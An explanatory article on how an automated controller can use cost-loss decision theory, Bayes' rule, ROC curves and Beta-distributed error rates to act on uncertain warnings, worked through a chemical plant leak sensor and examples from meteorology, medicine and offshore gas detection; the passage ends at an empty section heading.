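# How an AI controller should weigh false alarms against missed hazards when both error rates are uncertain

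## How a warning is turned into an expected cost

An automated controller receives warnings and can take protective action without waiting for a person. It may mistakenly act when no hazard exists, providing protection that nobody needed, or fail to act on a real hazard and allow a loss that action would have prevented. Statistical decision theory measures both mistakes on the same scale. The controller calculates the probability of a hazard given the warning, multiplies it by the loss the hazard would cause, and compares the result with the cost of acting.

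The calculation is short, but its inputs are its weak point. An operator may have only a few trials to estimate how often the alarm sounds without cause or fails to sound when it should. To see how this uncertainty affects a decision, one first needs to do the calculation as if every number were exact.

Suppose a chemical plant has a leak sensor, and when it sounds, the controller can shut the plant down or let it run. A shutdown costs 1 unit, an unprotected leak costs 24, and a shutdown prevents all of that loss. Leaks occur in one shift in a thousand, and the operator treats this rate as known. The sensor has a much shorter record. It sounded in 19 of 20 test leaks and in 4 of 200 shifts without a leak.

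Radar engineers worked out the detection half of this problem. Fehlner, writing for the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, credits two papers by J. I. Marcum from 1947 and 1948 with the definitive statistical account of how the chance of detecting a steady echo depends on its strength relative to the noise. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, then asked in general terms how an observer should decide whether a fluctuating voltage contains a signal or only noise. Psychologists soon applied the mathematics to hearing (Acoustics Today, 2021). Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, traces the underlying idea, that a sensation is a noisy measurement, to Gustav Fechner in 1860.

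The cost side of the calculation comes mainly from meteorology. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, dates the cost-loss model to a 1922 paper by Ångström on the effectiveness of weather warnings. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, credits Thompson and Brier (1955) with showing that the model's decision rule gives the best long-run results. Pauker and Kassirer derived a similar rule for medicine in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), using two probabilities of disease to decide whether to withhold treatment, test further or treat at once.

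### Four outcomes and two error rates

Each shift has one of four outcomes: a hit (a leak and an alarm), a false alarm (an alarm but no leak), a miss (a leak but no alarm), or a correct silence (neither).

Three numbers determine how often each outcome happens. The base rate s is the probability of a leak in a given shift before anyone has heard an alarm, which is 0.001 in the plant. The hit rate H is the share of real leaks that set off the alarm, which is 19/20, or 0.95, so the miss rate (1−H) is 0.05. The false-alarm rate F is the share of leak-free shifts in which the alarm sounds, which is 4/200, or 0.02. If C is the action cost and L is the loss from an unprotected leak, a controller that shuts down at every alarm can expect the following:

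| Outcome | Leak | Alarm | Probability per shift | Expected count in 100,000 shifts | Cost each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | yes | yes | sH | 95 | C = 1 |
| False alarm | no | yes | (1−s)F | 1,998 | C = 1 |
| Miss | yes | no | s(1−H) | 5 | L = 24 |
| Correct silence | no | no | (1−s)(1−F) | 97,902 | 0 |

Accuracy is a nearly useless way to grade a sensor for rare hazards. The plant's sensor is right in 98.0% of shifts, but a sensor that never gave a warning would be right in 99.9%. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, reproduces an early example of this problem, the results of 2,803 tornado forecasts that Finley published in 1884. Of these, 96.6% were correct, but a critic replied that Finley could have reached 98.2% by forecasting "no tornado" every time.

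Writers use "false-alarm rate" for two different fractions. F is the number of false alarms divided by the number of hazard-free shifts. The false-alarm share is the number of false alarms divided by the number of all alarms. For the plant's sensor, F is 2% but the false-alarm share is about 95%. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times and was wrong 72 times, so his false-alarm share was 72%. But there were 2,752 occasions without a tornado, so his F was only 2.6%.

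Specialists confuse the two as well. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) gave a "false alarm rate" of 0.76 for American tornado warnings in 2003, meaning that 76% of the warnings were false. Their *CORRIGENDUM* (2009) changed the term to "false alarm ratio". It also reported that, of 26 articles surveyed in American Meteorological Society journals that used these terms, 10 departed from the accepted definitions. An engineer who copies a published "false alarm rate" into a controller should therefore check what the author divided by. If the plant's engineer entered the 95% share where F belongs, the controller would treat an alarm as almost uninformative and would never order a shutdown.

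### From an alarm to a probability

The hit rate is the probability of an alarm given a leak. The controller needs the reverse, the probability p of a leak given an alarm, and Bayes' rule supplies it. Alarms arise in two ways. In a fraction sH of all shifts there is a leak and the alarm sounds; in a fraction (1−s)F there is no leak and the alarm sounds anyway. The hazard probability after an alarm is the part of that total that comes from leaks:

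p = sH / (sH + (1−s)F)

For the plant, the probability that an alarm is real is 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.01998), or about 4.5%. The counts in the table give the same result, since 95 of the 2,093 alarms are real.

The figure is low, even though the sensor detects 95% of leaks and sounds in only 2% of quiet shifts, because the base rate of leaks is low. Quiet shifts outnumber leaks by 999 to 1, so the sensor gives far more false alarms than correct warnings.

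The alarm's effect is easier to see in odds. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* uses the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is with a signal than without one. For a bare alarm that ratio is H/F, here 47.5. The alarm multiplies the odds of a leak by 47.5, raising them from 1 to 999 to about 1 to 21. It is strong evidence, but a leak is still unlikely after it. Silence is also informative. Only 5 of the 97,907 silent shifts contain a leak, and a controller has no reason to shut down in any of them.

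### The cost-loss rule

Suppose the alarm has sounded and the probability of a leak is p. If the controller shuts down, it pays C whether or not there is a leak. If it lets the plant run, it pays L with probability p and nothing otherwise, which averages pL. Shutting down is cheaper when C is less than pL, which is to say when

p > C/L

The action threshold is the ratio C/L, which for the plant is 1/24, or about 4.2%. The hazard probability of 4.5% is above this threshold, so the controller shuts the plant down. Ignoring the alarm has an expected loss of about 1.09, while shutting down costs 1.

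The difference of 0.09 is a small margin. It comes from a plug-in estimate, which treats the best single estimate of each rate as exact, and one more false alarm in the 200 test shifts would have reversed the answer. As Carter states the rule, either course will do when the probability equals C/L exactly, because both cost the same on average.

A threshold of 4.2% is ordinary for this kind of decision, though it may look overcautious because it means shutting down for a leak that is very probably not there. The ratios that Richardson collected from published studies include 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. Palmer and Richardson explain the rule in *Decisions, decisions…!* with an example ratio of 0.1, at which a user should take precautions whenever the forecast probability exceeds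 one in ten.

With a threshold this low, converting probabilities into a plain yes or no before they reach the controller can make it miss hazards. Carter observed that a forecaster who announces whichever outcome is more likely in effect assumes a C/L of 0.5 for every user. A plant controller that waited until a leak was more likely than not would ignore every alarm from this sensor.

The rule requires someone to write down the costs. Economou, Stephenson and colleagues argue in *A decision theoretic approach for issuing natural hazard warnings* that an agency that issues warnings "should have no right doing so if it is not able to quantify losses". They examined a tool that the UK Met Office used to suggest severe-weather warnings. The tool chose a colour from a grid of likelihood against impact, with no stated loss for a false alarm, and they concluded that nobody could tell whether its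 rule was the best one for anybody. When they wrote out loss tables for a householder and a forecaster, and chose the warning with the lowest expected loss, the warnings differed from those the Met Office had issued. Their method also covers more than two actions, because the controller computes the expected cost of each and chooses the action with the lowest.

Richardson shows that the rule keeps its form when the user replaces monetary costs with utilities, numbers that express how bad each outcome is for that user. An operator that a single leak would bankrupt has reason to shut down at a probability below 4.2%, because the C/L threshold minimises only the long-run average expense, and the operator may not stay in business that long.

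The controller's probabilities must also be calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. For example, if a calibrated controller gives each of many alarms a 4.5% probability of being a leak, about 4.5% of them will turn out to be leaks. Richardson's proof that C/L is the best threshold assumes calibrated probabilities. A controller whose probabilities are too high or too low will act too often or too rarely, even if its costs are exact.

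### When action averts only part of the loss

So far a shutdown has prevented all the damage. Often it will not, because some gas escapes before the valves close. Richardson handles this by giving each of the four combinations of action and outcome its own cost. The threshold then becomes the cost of acting divided by the protectable loss, the part of the loss that action can prevent. If a shutdown averts a fraction e of the loss, the controller should act when

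p > C/(eL)

Damage that happens either way doesn't affect the comparison. If a shutdown prevents 80% of the damage (e = 0.8), the plant's threshold rises from 4.2% to 5.2%. The probability of a hazard after an alarm is only 4.5%, so the controller should let the plant run. The break-even point is e ≈ 0.92, which means a shutdown is worthwhile only if it prevents more than about 92% of the damage. An engineer might well struggle to estimate that fraction to within ten percentage points.

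Medicine has a close parallel. In *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk*, Felder and Mayrhofer (2017) point out that the standard treatment threshold covers only the risk of a wrong diagnosis, and they extend it to treatments that sometimes fail. Similarly, the loss in a controller's formula should be the loss that action can prevent, which may be much smaller than the total damage from an accident.

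### The cost of the whole warning system

The cost-loss rule settles what to do about one alarm. An operator also wants to know whether it pays to have the alarm connected at all, and that calls for an average over all shifts, most of them silent. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, derives it by adding up the four outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For a controller that acts on every alarm, the expected cost per shift is

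sL − s(L−C)H + (1−s)CF

The term sL is the expected cost of never acting. Each hit saves L−C, because the plant pays for a shutdown instead of a leak, and each false alarm adds C. Over a thousand shifts, never acting costs 24. Hits save 21.85 and false alarms add 19.98, so acting on the warnings costs 22.13. A perfect sensor would reduce the cost to 1, and a permanent shutdown would raise it to 1,000.

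The sensor therefore saves 1.87 per thousand shifts out of a possible 23. Richardson calls this fraction the value of a forecast, and here it is about 8%. Value depends heavily on the user's C/L, and he shows that it peaks at H−F when C/L equals the base rate. If an unprotected leak cost 1,000 times as much as a shutdown, the same sensor would deliver 93% of the saving possible with a perfect one.

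Finley's forecasts were less accurate than his critic's rule of never forecasting a tornado, but following them could still have cost less. He caught 28 of 51 tornadoes with 100 warnings. If precautions worked fully, anyone for whom an unprotected tornado cost between about 3.6 and 117 times as much as the precautions would have done better to follow his warnings than to ignore tornadoes or take precautions every time.

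Stephenson's formula is linear in H and in F, so an extra percentage point on each rate changes the expected cost by its own fixed amount, wherever the rate starts. In the plant, one more point on F adds 9.99 per thousand shifts, while one more point on H saves 0.23. Raising the hit rate from 95% to 100% would save 1.15 per thousand shifts, and halving the false-alarm rate to 1% would save 9.99. Reducing false alarms saves more because, at one leak in a thousand shifts, the sensor has 999 chances to give a false alarm for each chance to miss a leak. Catching every leak would matter more if leaks were common or far more costly.

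Stephenson assumes a constant base rate and independent shifts, but a real sensor that drifts may give false alarms for days on end. The average cost is the same whether or not the shifts are independent, but he notes that clustering generally widens the spread around it.

### Moving the trigger level

Most sensors measure a quantity, such as the concentration of gas in the air, and sound an alarm when the reading passes a trigger level. Readings vary at random, so a shift with no leak can produce a high reading, and a leak can produce a low one. Lowering the trigger therefore catches more leaks but causes more false alarms. Plotting the hit rate H against the false alarm rate F for every possible trigger level gives a curve that rises from (0, 0), where the alarm never sounds, to (1, 1), where it always does. This is called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve. Glahn (2004)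 recalls that Ian Mason brought it into meteorology in the early 1980s, building on work by John Swets.

Wixted stresses that a pair of error rates reflects both how well the instrument distinguishes hazardous from safe conditions and how readily it sounds the alarm. Changing the plant's alarm threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other, so only a better sensor can lower both.

To find the cheapest point, Stephenson sets the derivative of the expected cost with respect to F to zero. At that point the slope of the curve satisfies

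dH/dF = (C/(L−C)) × ((1−s)/s)

Lowering the trigger raises both F and H. Each small step down is worth taking as long as the rise in H divided by the rise in F exceeds the right-hand side. The curve flattens as F grows, so lowering the trigger eventually stops being worthwhile. In the plant, the right-hand side is 999/23, or about 43. The 999 comes from the rarity of leaks and favours a high trigger, while the 23 comes from the stakes and favours a low one. Landy describes the same tension for airport baggage screeners, who should be quick to raise the alarm because a missed bomb does so much harm, but slow to raise it because bombs are so rare.

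The slope condition is stricter than the cost-loss rule for a bare alarm. The slope of the curve at any trigger level equals the likelihood ratio for a reading that only just reaches that level. When the trigger is set to minimize expected cost, a reading that barely sets off the alarm therefore indicates a hazard probability of exactly C/L, and stronger readings indicate higher probabilities. The plant's 4.5% is an average over all readings above the trigger, so it can exceed C/L even if many of those readings indicate probabilities far below C/L.

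A rough calculation suggests that this could matter a great deal. It is rough because the tests fix only one point on the sensor's curve, so the curve's shape is a guess. Stephenson's worked example uses a convenient family of curves on which the odds of an alarm when the hazard is present are a constant multiple of the odds when it is absent. If the plant's sensor followed such a curve, the slope at the present setting would be about 2.4, far below 43, and only about 1 in 400 readings that just set off the alarm would come from a leak. The setting with the lowest expected cost would have a false-alarm rate of about 0.4% and a hit rate of about 78%. Although it would miss more than a fifth of leaks, it would reduce the expected cost from 22.1 to about 9.8 per thousand shifts.

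The plant's controller cannot make that change because its trigger level is fixed. It learns only that the alarm has sounded, so it has to use the 4.5% to choose between shutting down and carrying on. The calculation suggests that the margin is thin partly because the trigger is probably too sensitive for these costs.

A high trigger is not always best. CAWCR notes that when a missed event is very costly, deliberately over-forecasting a rare event can be justified despite the many false alarms, as with fog at airports. If a leak at the plant cost 2,400, the required slope would fall from 43 to about 0.4, and on the same assumed curve the present trigger would not be sensitive enough.

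### Very rare hazards

How many warnings per event can an operator afford? Acting on every alarm beats never acting only if the money spent on shutdowns is less than the losses that the hits avert. Written out, that is a limit on the number of warnings issued for each event that occurs:

warnings per event < H / (C/L)

For the plant, the limit is 0.95 × 24, or 22.8 alarms per leak. The sensor sounds about 20.9 times per leak, so over many shifts the system is worth running, by the same thin margin as before.

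Stephenson draws a much stronger conclusion for very rare events: a warning system has a lower expected cost than doing nothing only if it issues warnings much less often than the events occur. This conclusion assumes that the hit rate H falls towards zero as events become rarer, so it does not by itself rule out the plant's sensor, which sounds 21 times as often as leaks happen. Stephenson expects the hit rate to fall this way in weather forecasting because forecasts and outcomes typically become independent as events become more extreme, so forecasts of the most extreme storms seldom coincide with the storms. As H shrinks, so does the limit H/(C/L), which eventually drops below one warning per event.

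A leak sensor doesn't necessarily behave that way. If better pipework makes leaks ten times rarer, the sensor can respond to each remaining leak as well as before, and the limit stays at 22.8 warnings per leak. The premise is more plausible for a controller whose warnings come from a predictive model, since the model may predict the rarest hazards worst.

A weaker result holds whatever happens to the hit rate. For warnings to reduce expected cost, the false-alarm rate has to fall roughly in proportion to the base rate. If leaks were ten times rarer and the hit rate stayed the same, F would have to be below about 0.22% for the system to cost less than doing nothing. The present sensor sounds in 2% of quiet shifts, so fewer than one in 200 of its alarms would signal a real leak, and the controller would do better to ignore them. These results concern average cost. Stephenson also shows that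 an operator who mainly fears a very large total loss has reason to accept more false alarms.

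## Why the two error rates are hard to measure

The plant's false-alarm rate comes from 200 shifts without a leak, but its miss rate comes from only 20 leaks, all staged by engineers. At three shifts a day, 200 shifts without a leak take about ten weeks, while 20 real leaks, at one per thousand shifts, would take about 18 years. For rare hazards, operators therefore usually have to estimate the miss rate from drills, simulations or a handful of past accidents.

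Medical tests can show the same imbalance. *Dynamics of trachoma infection in West Africa* estimated that a PCR test for this eye infection correctly cleared between 93% and 96% of uninfected people and detected between 88% and 98% of infected people.

### From counts to a distribution

Many different hit rates could produce a record of 19 out of 20. A sensor that detects 85% of leaks would catch 19 or more of 20 test leaks about 18% of the time. Statisticians express this uncertainty about a rate with the Beta distribution, a family of curves over the possible values between 0 and 1. Two numbers, a and b, determine the curve, which has a mean of a/(a+b).

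The rule for updating it is simple. An engineer who starts from Beta(a, b) and then sees r events in n trials ends with Beta(a + r, b + n − r). Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, interpret the starting values as imaginary earlier data: a events in a + b trials. The usual starting point, or prior, is Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate as equally plausible. For the plant it gives the following:

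| | Hit rate H | False-alarm rate F |
|---|---|---|
| Test record | 19 of 20 leaks | 4 of 200 quiet shifts |
| Plug-in estimate | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Distribution | Beta(20, 2) | Beta(5, 197) |
| Mean | 0.909 | 0.0248 |
| 95% range | 0.76 to 0.99 | 0.008 to 0.05 |

Both means are worse than the plug-in estimates because the uniform prior adds one imaginary event and one imaginary non-event to each record. The plant's margin is thin enough for a shift of that size to matter.

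The false-alarm rate, F, is much less certain in proportion than the hit rate, H, although H has the wider range in percentage points. The top of F's range is six times the bottom, while the top of H's is only 1.3 times the bottom. An alarm multiplies the odds of a leak by H/F, so most of the uncertainty in that multiplier comes from F, even though F has ten times as many trials behind it. The proportional precision of a small rate depends mainly on how many events the engineer has counted, and the plant's F is based on four false alarms. The miss rate is based on a single miss, and its range is about 1% to 24%.

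The choice of prior also matters a little. Statisticians often use Beta(0.5, 0.5) instead, which would give means of 0.929 and 0.0224. Neither prior is very realistic, since both put half their weight on false-alarm rates above 50%, and no engineer would have bought a sensor with a rate that high. Winkler and colleagues recommend asking an expert for an average rate and for a value that the rate very probably doesn't exceed, then fitting a Beta distribution to the two answers.

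### When the sensor has never failed

Suppose the sensor had caught all 20 test leaks. The plug-in estimate of its miss rate would be zero, which is not credible. Under the rule of three, n trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate is q, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1−q)^n, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n because ln 0.05 is about −3.

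*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. With 20 leaks and no misses, the rule gives a limit of 15%, slightly above the exact 14%. Lowering the limit to 5% would take 60 leaks without a miss, and 1% would take 300.

The prior matters much more when the count is zero. Winkler and colleagues compared several priors that statisticians regard as neutral. For 20 trials without an event, the upper bound on the rate, at 95% probability, ranged from almost zero to 13%, depending on the prior.

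They also show that a seemingly cautious upper limit on the false-alarm rate, F, can make a decision less cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000. By the rule of three, F is no more than 3/13,000, and Bayes' rule then gives a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. When they instead used a prior based on expert advice, the average false-alarm rate was 1/14,000 and the chance rose to 5.3%. Using a deliberately high F had therefore reduced the estimated chance of a real disorder by about two-thirds.

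In the plant, too, padding F makes the controller more likely to ignore an alarm. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several such limits. An engineer should therefore use the average of each distribution, or the whole distribution, and express caution through the costs assigned to the errors.

### The Santa Clara survey

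In early April 2020, Bendavid and colleagues tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the new coronavirus. Fifty, or 1.5%, tested positive. After adjusting for differences between their volunteers and the county's population, the team estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected, 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases. That implied a death rate among the infected of 0.12% to 0.2%, while estimates from other outbreaks ranged from 0.5% to 1%.

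Here a positive test is the alarm, and the base rate is unknown. Laboratories had measured F, the false-alarm rate, by running the test on 401 samples known to contain no antibodies. Two came up positive, a rate of 0.5%. At that rate, about 17 of the 50 positives in the survey would be false, and at 1.5% all 50 could be. The trials did not rule out a rate of 1.5%, because a test with that rate would produce two or fewer false positives in 401 samples about 6% of the time.

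In *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, Gelman and Carpenter (2020) fit one model to all the counts, including 103 positive results from 122 samples known to contain antibodies. They gave each unknown rate a uniform prior. Their 95% interval for the share of people infected ran from 0 to 1.8%.

Bendavid's team then pooled more trials and found a low overall rate of false positives, 16 in 3,324 samples. *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing* (Gelman and Vehtari, 2022) lists the 13 studies separately. Seven of them had no false positives in 2,412 samples, while the other six had 16 in 912, or 1.8%. If the rate had been the same everywhere, the largest study, with 1,102 samples, should have produced about five false positives, but it produced none. The test's false-alarm rate evidently varied between studies, and nobody knew which rate applied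 in Santa Clara.

Gelman and Carpenter therefore let each study have its own error rates, drawn from a common distribution. With weak assumptions about how much the rates vary between studies, the interval for the share of people infected widened to between 0 and 16%. The upper end was high because only three studies had measured the hit rate. When they assumed the rates vary only modestly, the interval narrowed to between 0.1% and 2.1%.

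The survey team's published paper, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), still concludes that infections were probably far more common than confirmed cases. It estimates that 1.2% of residents had been infected, or 2.8% after demographic weighting. Gelman and Carpenter argued that the counts fitted both the team's claims and an infection rate near zero, so they could not support the claim that infections were 50 to 85 times as common as confirmed cases. They did not argue that nobody had been infected.

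A controller that acts on single alarms would have been even worse off. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* calculated the probability that a positive result in the survey was real, and the plausible values covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. The plant avoids part of this problem because its operator treats the base rate of leaks as known, but it would face the whole problem if the operator estimated that rate by counting the sensor's own alarms.

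### Action hides the outcome

More data would narrow these ranges if every trial had a clear result, but a controller's own actions can make the result unclear. If it shuts the plant down at the first sign of trouble and no gas escapes, the alarm may have been false, or the shutdown may have prevented a leak. Engineers can sometimes find out by inspecting the pipe, but if the controller acted on a forecast of failure, there may be no damage to find.

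The direction of the error depends on how the operator records such cases. The 100,000 shifts in the earlier table included 95 hits, 1,998 false alarms and 5 misses. If every shutdown came early enough to leave no trace of a leak, an operator who files them all as false alarms will calculate an F of 2.1%, barely above the true 2%, but a hit rate of zero, because the only leaks on record are the five misses. An operator who files them all as successes will calculate an F of zero and a hit rate of 99.8%.

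*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same gap in lending, where it is usually called the selective labels problem. A lender sees whether an approved borrower repays, but never learns whether a rejected applicant would have done so. Old records therefore make it easy to test a stricter rule, but not a more lenient one. Similarly, the plant's records cannot settle whether a less sensitive trigger would be safe, because they don't show what would have happened without a shutdown in the cases where the present controller shut down and the new one would not have. D'Amour shows that, without further assumptions, the uncertainty about a new system's cost grows in proportion to the share of such cases.

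*Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) explains why a statistical correction often fails. The standard method gives more weight to untreated cases that resemble the treated ones, so it needs some randomness in who receives treatment, and a rule that always acts above a fixed threshold provides none. The remaining options are to pause the intervention for a while or to withhold it at random from some cases, and then use the untreated group to get an unbiased measure of accuracy.

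Chen and colleagues also derive the conditions under which carelessly pooling treated and untreated cases leads to choosing the worse of two models. When an intervention prevents harm, harm still occurs in the cases it cannot help, so the pooled data overstate the performance of a model that gives those cases high scores. They also make a model that is good at finding preventable hazards look worse than it is.

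Few operators of dangerous plants would agree to ignore alarms at random. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) studies how many deliberate interventions it takes to detect that a model's predictions are changing the outcomes they predict. The paper concludes that if the effect is subtle and the interventions would be costly or unethical, deploying the model may be inappropriate unless some other method can detect the effect.

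### Test hazards are easier than real ones

Drills avoid the problem of missing outcomes because the engineers know they released the gas. However, people who stage a leak tend to stage one the sensor can detect, so drills usually overstate H.

Hilditch and McNay's *Addressing the Problem of Poor Gas Leak Detection Rates* compares the results of simulated gas leaks with the official record of real leaks on offshore platforms in British waters from 1992 to 2015. Detectors found 62 of the 64 simulated leaks (97%), while fixed detection systems found 1,349 of the 2,619 real ones (51.5%). If the plant's true hit rate were 51.5% and everything else stayed the same, the probability of a leak after an alarm would be 2.5% instead of 4.5%.

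Hilditch and McNay found little support for the usual industry explanation that many real leaks are smaller than the detectors are meant to catch. Excluding minor releases raises the detection rate only to 55.5%, and even among major releases it was 64%. Detector placement also differs, because all the simulations used a standard layout with about five metres between detectors. When Hilditch and McNay examined 27 real layouts, fewer than half followed that approach, and fewer than half of those reached typical coverage targets. The gap between simulated and real detection rates therefore probably reflects both easier leaks and better-placed detectors in the simulations.

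The official record is uncertain. In *How do we define good practice for Fire and Gas Detector Mapping?*, Jones (2020) cites an analysis of 2001 to 2008 in which 69% of "significant" releases, the middle category, went undetected. Hilditch and McNay put that share at 45% over a longer period.

A test set can also be too easy because it includes hazards that people have already noticed. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) cites an evaluation by Kamran and colleagues of a hospital model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They measured the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The result was 0.87 across all predictions, 0.62 for those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 for those made before clinicians had ordered a first test or treatment.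 The model was apparently relying in part on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

Quiet trials can also be too easy, which makes them understate F. HSE's *Fire and Gas Detection*, a guidance page from Britain's safety regulator, lists low sunlight, fog and reflections among the conditions that affect many gas detectors, though newer models cope better. A false-alarm test in a clean laboratory would include none of these conditions.

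### A component's rate is not the system's rate

Using a component's hit rate for the whole system normally overstates H, because the component can't detect hazards that never reach it. A camera that recognises every gun in view will still miss one inside a bag. Similarly, if gas from 80% of leaks reached the plant's sensor, and the sensor responded to 95% of those leaks, the hit rate for the whole system would be 76%.

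Jones argues that the industry has put much more effort into making detectors work on demand than into deciding where to place them. High-pressure gas leaves a hole as a thin jet and spreads out only further away, so it may pass between detectors placed in the obvious position, close to the likely source. On the Kittiwake platform in 2015, a release went undetected for 84 minutes while 1,670 kg of flammable material escaped.

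Poor coverage also limits how much a better sensor can reduce risk. ISA's *Guidance on the Evaluation of Fire, Combustible Gas and Toxic Gas System* (2018), a technical report from an automation engineers' society, says that coverage below 90% keeps the whole system from reducing risk by a factor of ten, because if more than a tenth of hazards never reach a detector, more than a tenth of the original risk remains. However, HSE's *Fixed flammable gas detector systems on offshore installations* acknowledges that it is hard to assess how well a network of detectors performs, as distinct from a single detector.

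Whether a system's false-alarm rate, F, is higher or lower than a single detector's depends on how the controller combines the detectors. If any one of ten detectors can shut the plant down, and each has an independent false-alarm rate of 2%, the system's F is about 18%. Requiring two detectors to agree lowers F, but it also lowers the hit rate, H.

### Alarms that share a cause

The 18% figure and the Beta distribution for F both assumed independence. The Beta distribution treated the 200 quiet shifts as separate trials, but if one week of fog caused all four false alarms, the operator has seen only one episode. The best estimate of F need not change much, but the range around it should widen. For example, if false alarms always came in runs of four, one episode in 200 shifts would be compatible with an F from about 0.5% to 11%, compared with 0.8% to 5% for independent shifts.

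Shared causes of error mislead a controller more when it treats a second alarm as confirmation. If a second sensor of the same quality sounds and its errors are independent, the odds of a leak multiply by 47.5 again and the probability rises from 4.5% to about 69%. If fog set off both sensors, the second alarm adds almost no evidence and the probability stays near 4.5%.

Assuming independence makes the estimate of F too low when both alarms must agree. It makes the estimate of H too high when either alarm is enough, because whatever hides a leak from one sensor may hide it from the other. For example, *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests* analyses four tests for chlamydia and allows for correlation between the two that look for the bacterium's DNA by similar methods, because they depend on the same biological mechanism.

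### Conditions drift

Even a perfect measurement describes the sensor only at the time it was taken. Jones notes that plant modifications and faulty detectors gradually reduce coverage, and he recommends a review whenever either occurs. HSE's *Leak / gas detection* warns that a detector can also fail unnoticed and read zero. In the control room, that reading looks the same as one from a working detector that has found no gas.

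These changes mostly make the true H lower than the measured one. On the British platforms, detection of significant leaks fell from about 70% in 1993 to an average of about 50% over the last 15 years of Hilditch and McNay's data. Detection of minor leaks fell from about 60% to an average of 38% over the last ten. Changes in reporting may explain some of the decline, since Hilditch and McNay found patterns in the records that looked unnatural.

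F can drift up or down. A dirty lens or a new source of vapour may raise it, while a sensor that is losing sensitivity may give fewer false alarms and appear to be improving. The Beta distribution does not reveal this drift, because it narrows with every added trial even if the sensor has changed since the early ones. An operator who suspects drift should give old counts less weight, or drop them, before recalibrating.

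### The costs are estimates too

The plant's shutdown cost (C = 1) and leak loss (L = 24) are also uncertain. They look firmer than the error rates only because nobody has put a range on them. C includes lost production, equipment wear and any danger in restarting. L depends on how much gas escapes, whether it ignites and who is nearby.

L, like the hit rate, is hard to estimate from few events, because a few very bad accidents can dominate the average. Suppose nine leaks in ten cause a loss of 2 units and the tenth causes a loss of 222, so the average is 24. An operator who has recorded ten leaks has a 35% chance of never having seen one of the large losses, and would then estimate L at 2 and set the action threshold at 50% instead of 4.2%. The operator therefore can't rely on past losses alone and has to ask people who understand the rare cases.

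One way to estimate the cost of a leak is to have engineers and accountants list the kinds of leak, give each a probability and a cost, and average the costs, weighted by probability. They can also use the method that Winkler and colleagues use for rates, in which experts give an average and a value that only one leak in twenty would exceed. Another way is to ask a manager for the largest number of needless shutdowns they would accept to stop one leak. An answer of 23 implies that a leak costs 24 times as much as a shutdown, because stopping the leak also takes a shutdown. If the leak cost implied by this answer is far from the itemised figure, one of the two estimates probably omits something.

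The answer also depends on whom the operator asks. D'Amour notes that the two kinds of error may hurt different parties. For example, a bad loan hurts the lender, while a wrongful refusal mainly hurts the applicant. At the plant, the company pays for every shutdown, but its neighbours may bear much of the damage from a leak. If the company counts only its own losses, L will be too low and the controller will let the plant run too often. Raising L to be safe can make the controller run the plant too rarely, and an engineer who raises both L and F will find it hard to tell which of these errors the controller now makes.

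## What the error bars change and what they leave alone

When the alarm sounds, the cost-loss rule needs a single probability of a leak, but the plant's test records give only a range for each error rate. An engineer can turn the two ranges into one probability in several ways, and at the plant these methods lead to different actions.

### Average first, then divide

In any shift, the probability of a leak that sets off the alarm is sH. If the engineer is unsure of H, that probability is the average of sH over all the values H might take, weighted by how plausible each one is. Statisticians write this average as E[sH]. In the same way, the probability of a false alarm is E[(1−s)F]. The hazard probability after an alarm is still the share of alarms that come from leaks:

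p = E[sH] / (E[sH] + E[(1−s)F])

This is a ratio of averages. *On Uncertainty in Medical Testing* (Winkler and Smith, 2004) derives it for a patient with a positive test and shows that if the base rate is independent of the two error rates, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bayes' rule with each rate replaced by its average. Uncertainty about the sensor then makes the calculation no harder.

With uniform priors, the plant's average hit rate is 0.909 and its average false-alarm rate is 0.0248. The probability of a leak after an alarm is then 0.000909 / (0.000909 + 0.02473), or 3.5%. Letting the plant run has an expected loss of 24 times that, or 0.85. A shutdown has a loss of 1, so the controller should let the plant run. With the plug-in estimate, the expected loss of letting it run was 1.09, which favored a shutdown.

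Most of the change comes from the false-alarm rate. Replacing only the plug-in F with its average lowers the expected loss from 1.09 to 0.89, while replacing only H lowers it to 1.04.

The width of the two ranges does not directly affect the decision. If the engineer's distributions had averaged 2% and 95%, the expected loss would have been 1.09 however wide they were. The decision flipped because the uniform prior moved the averages away from the plug-in estimates. Width also has no direct effect on the expected loss of the whole warning system, which is linear in H and in F. At the new averages, acting on every alarm has an expected loss of 27.8 per thousand shifts, compared with 24 for never acting.

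### The alarm is evidence about the sensor

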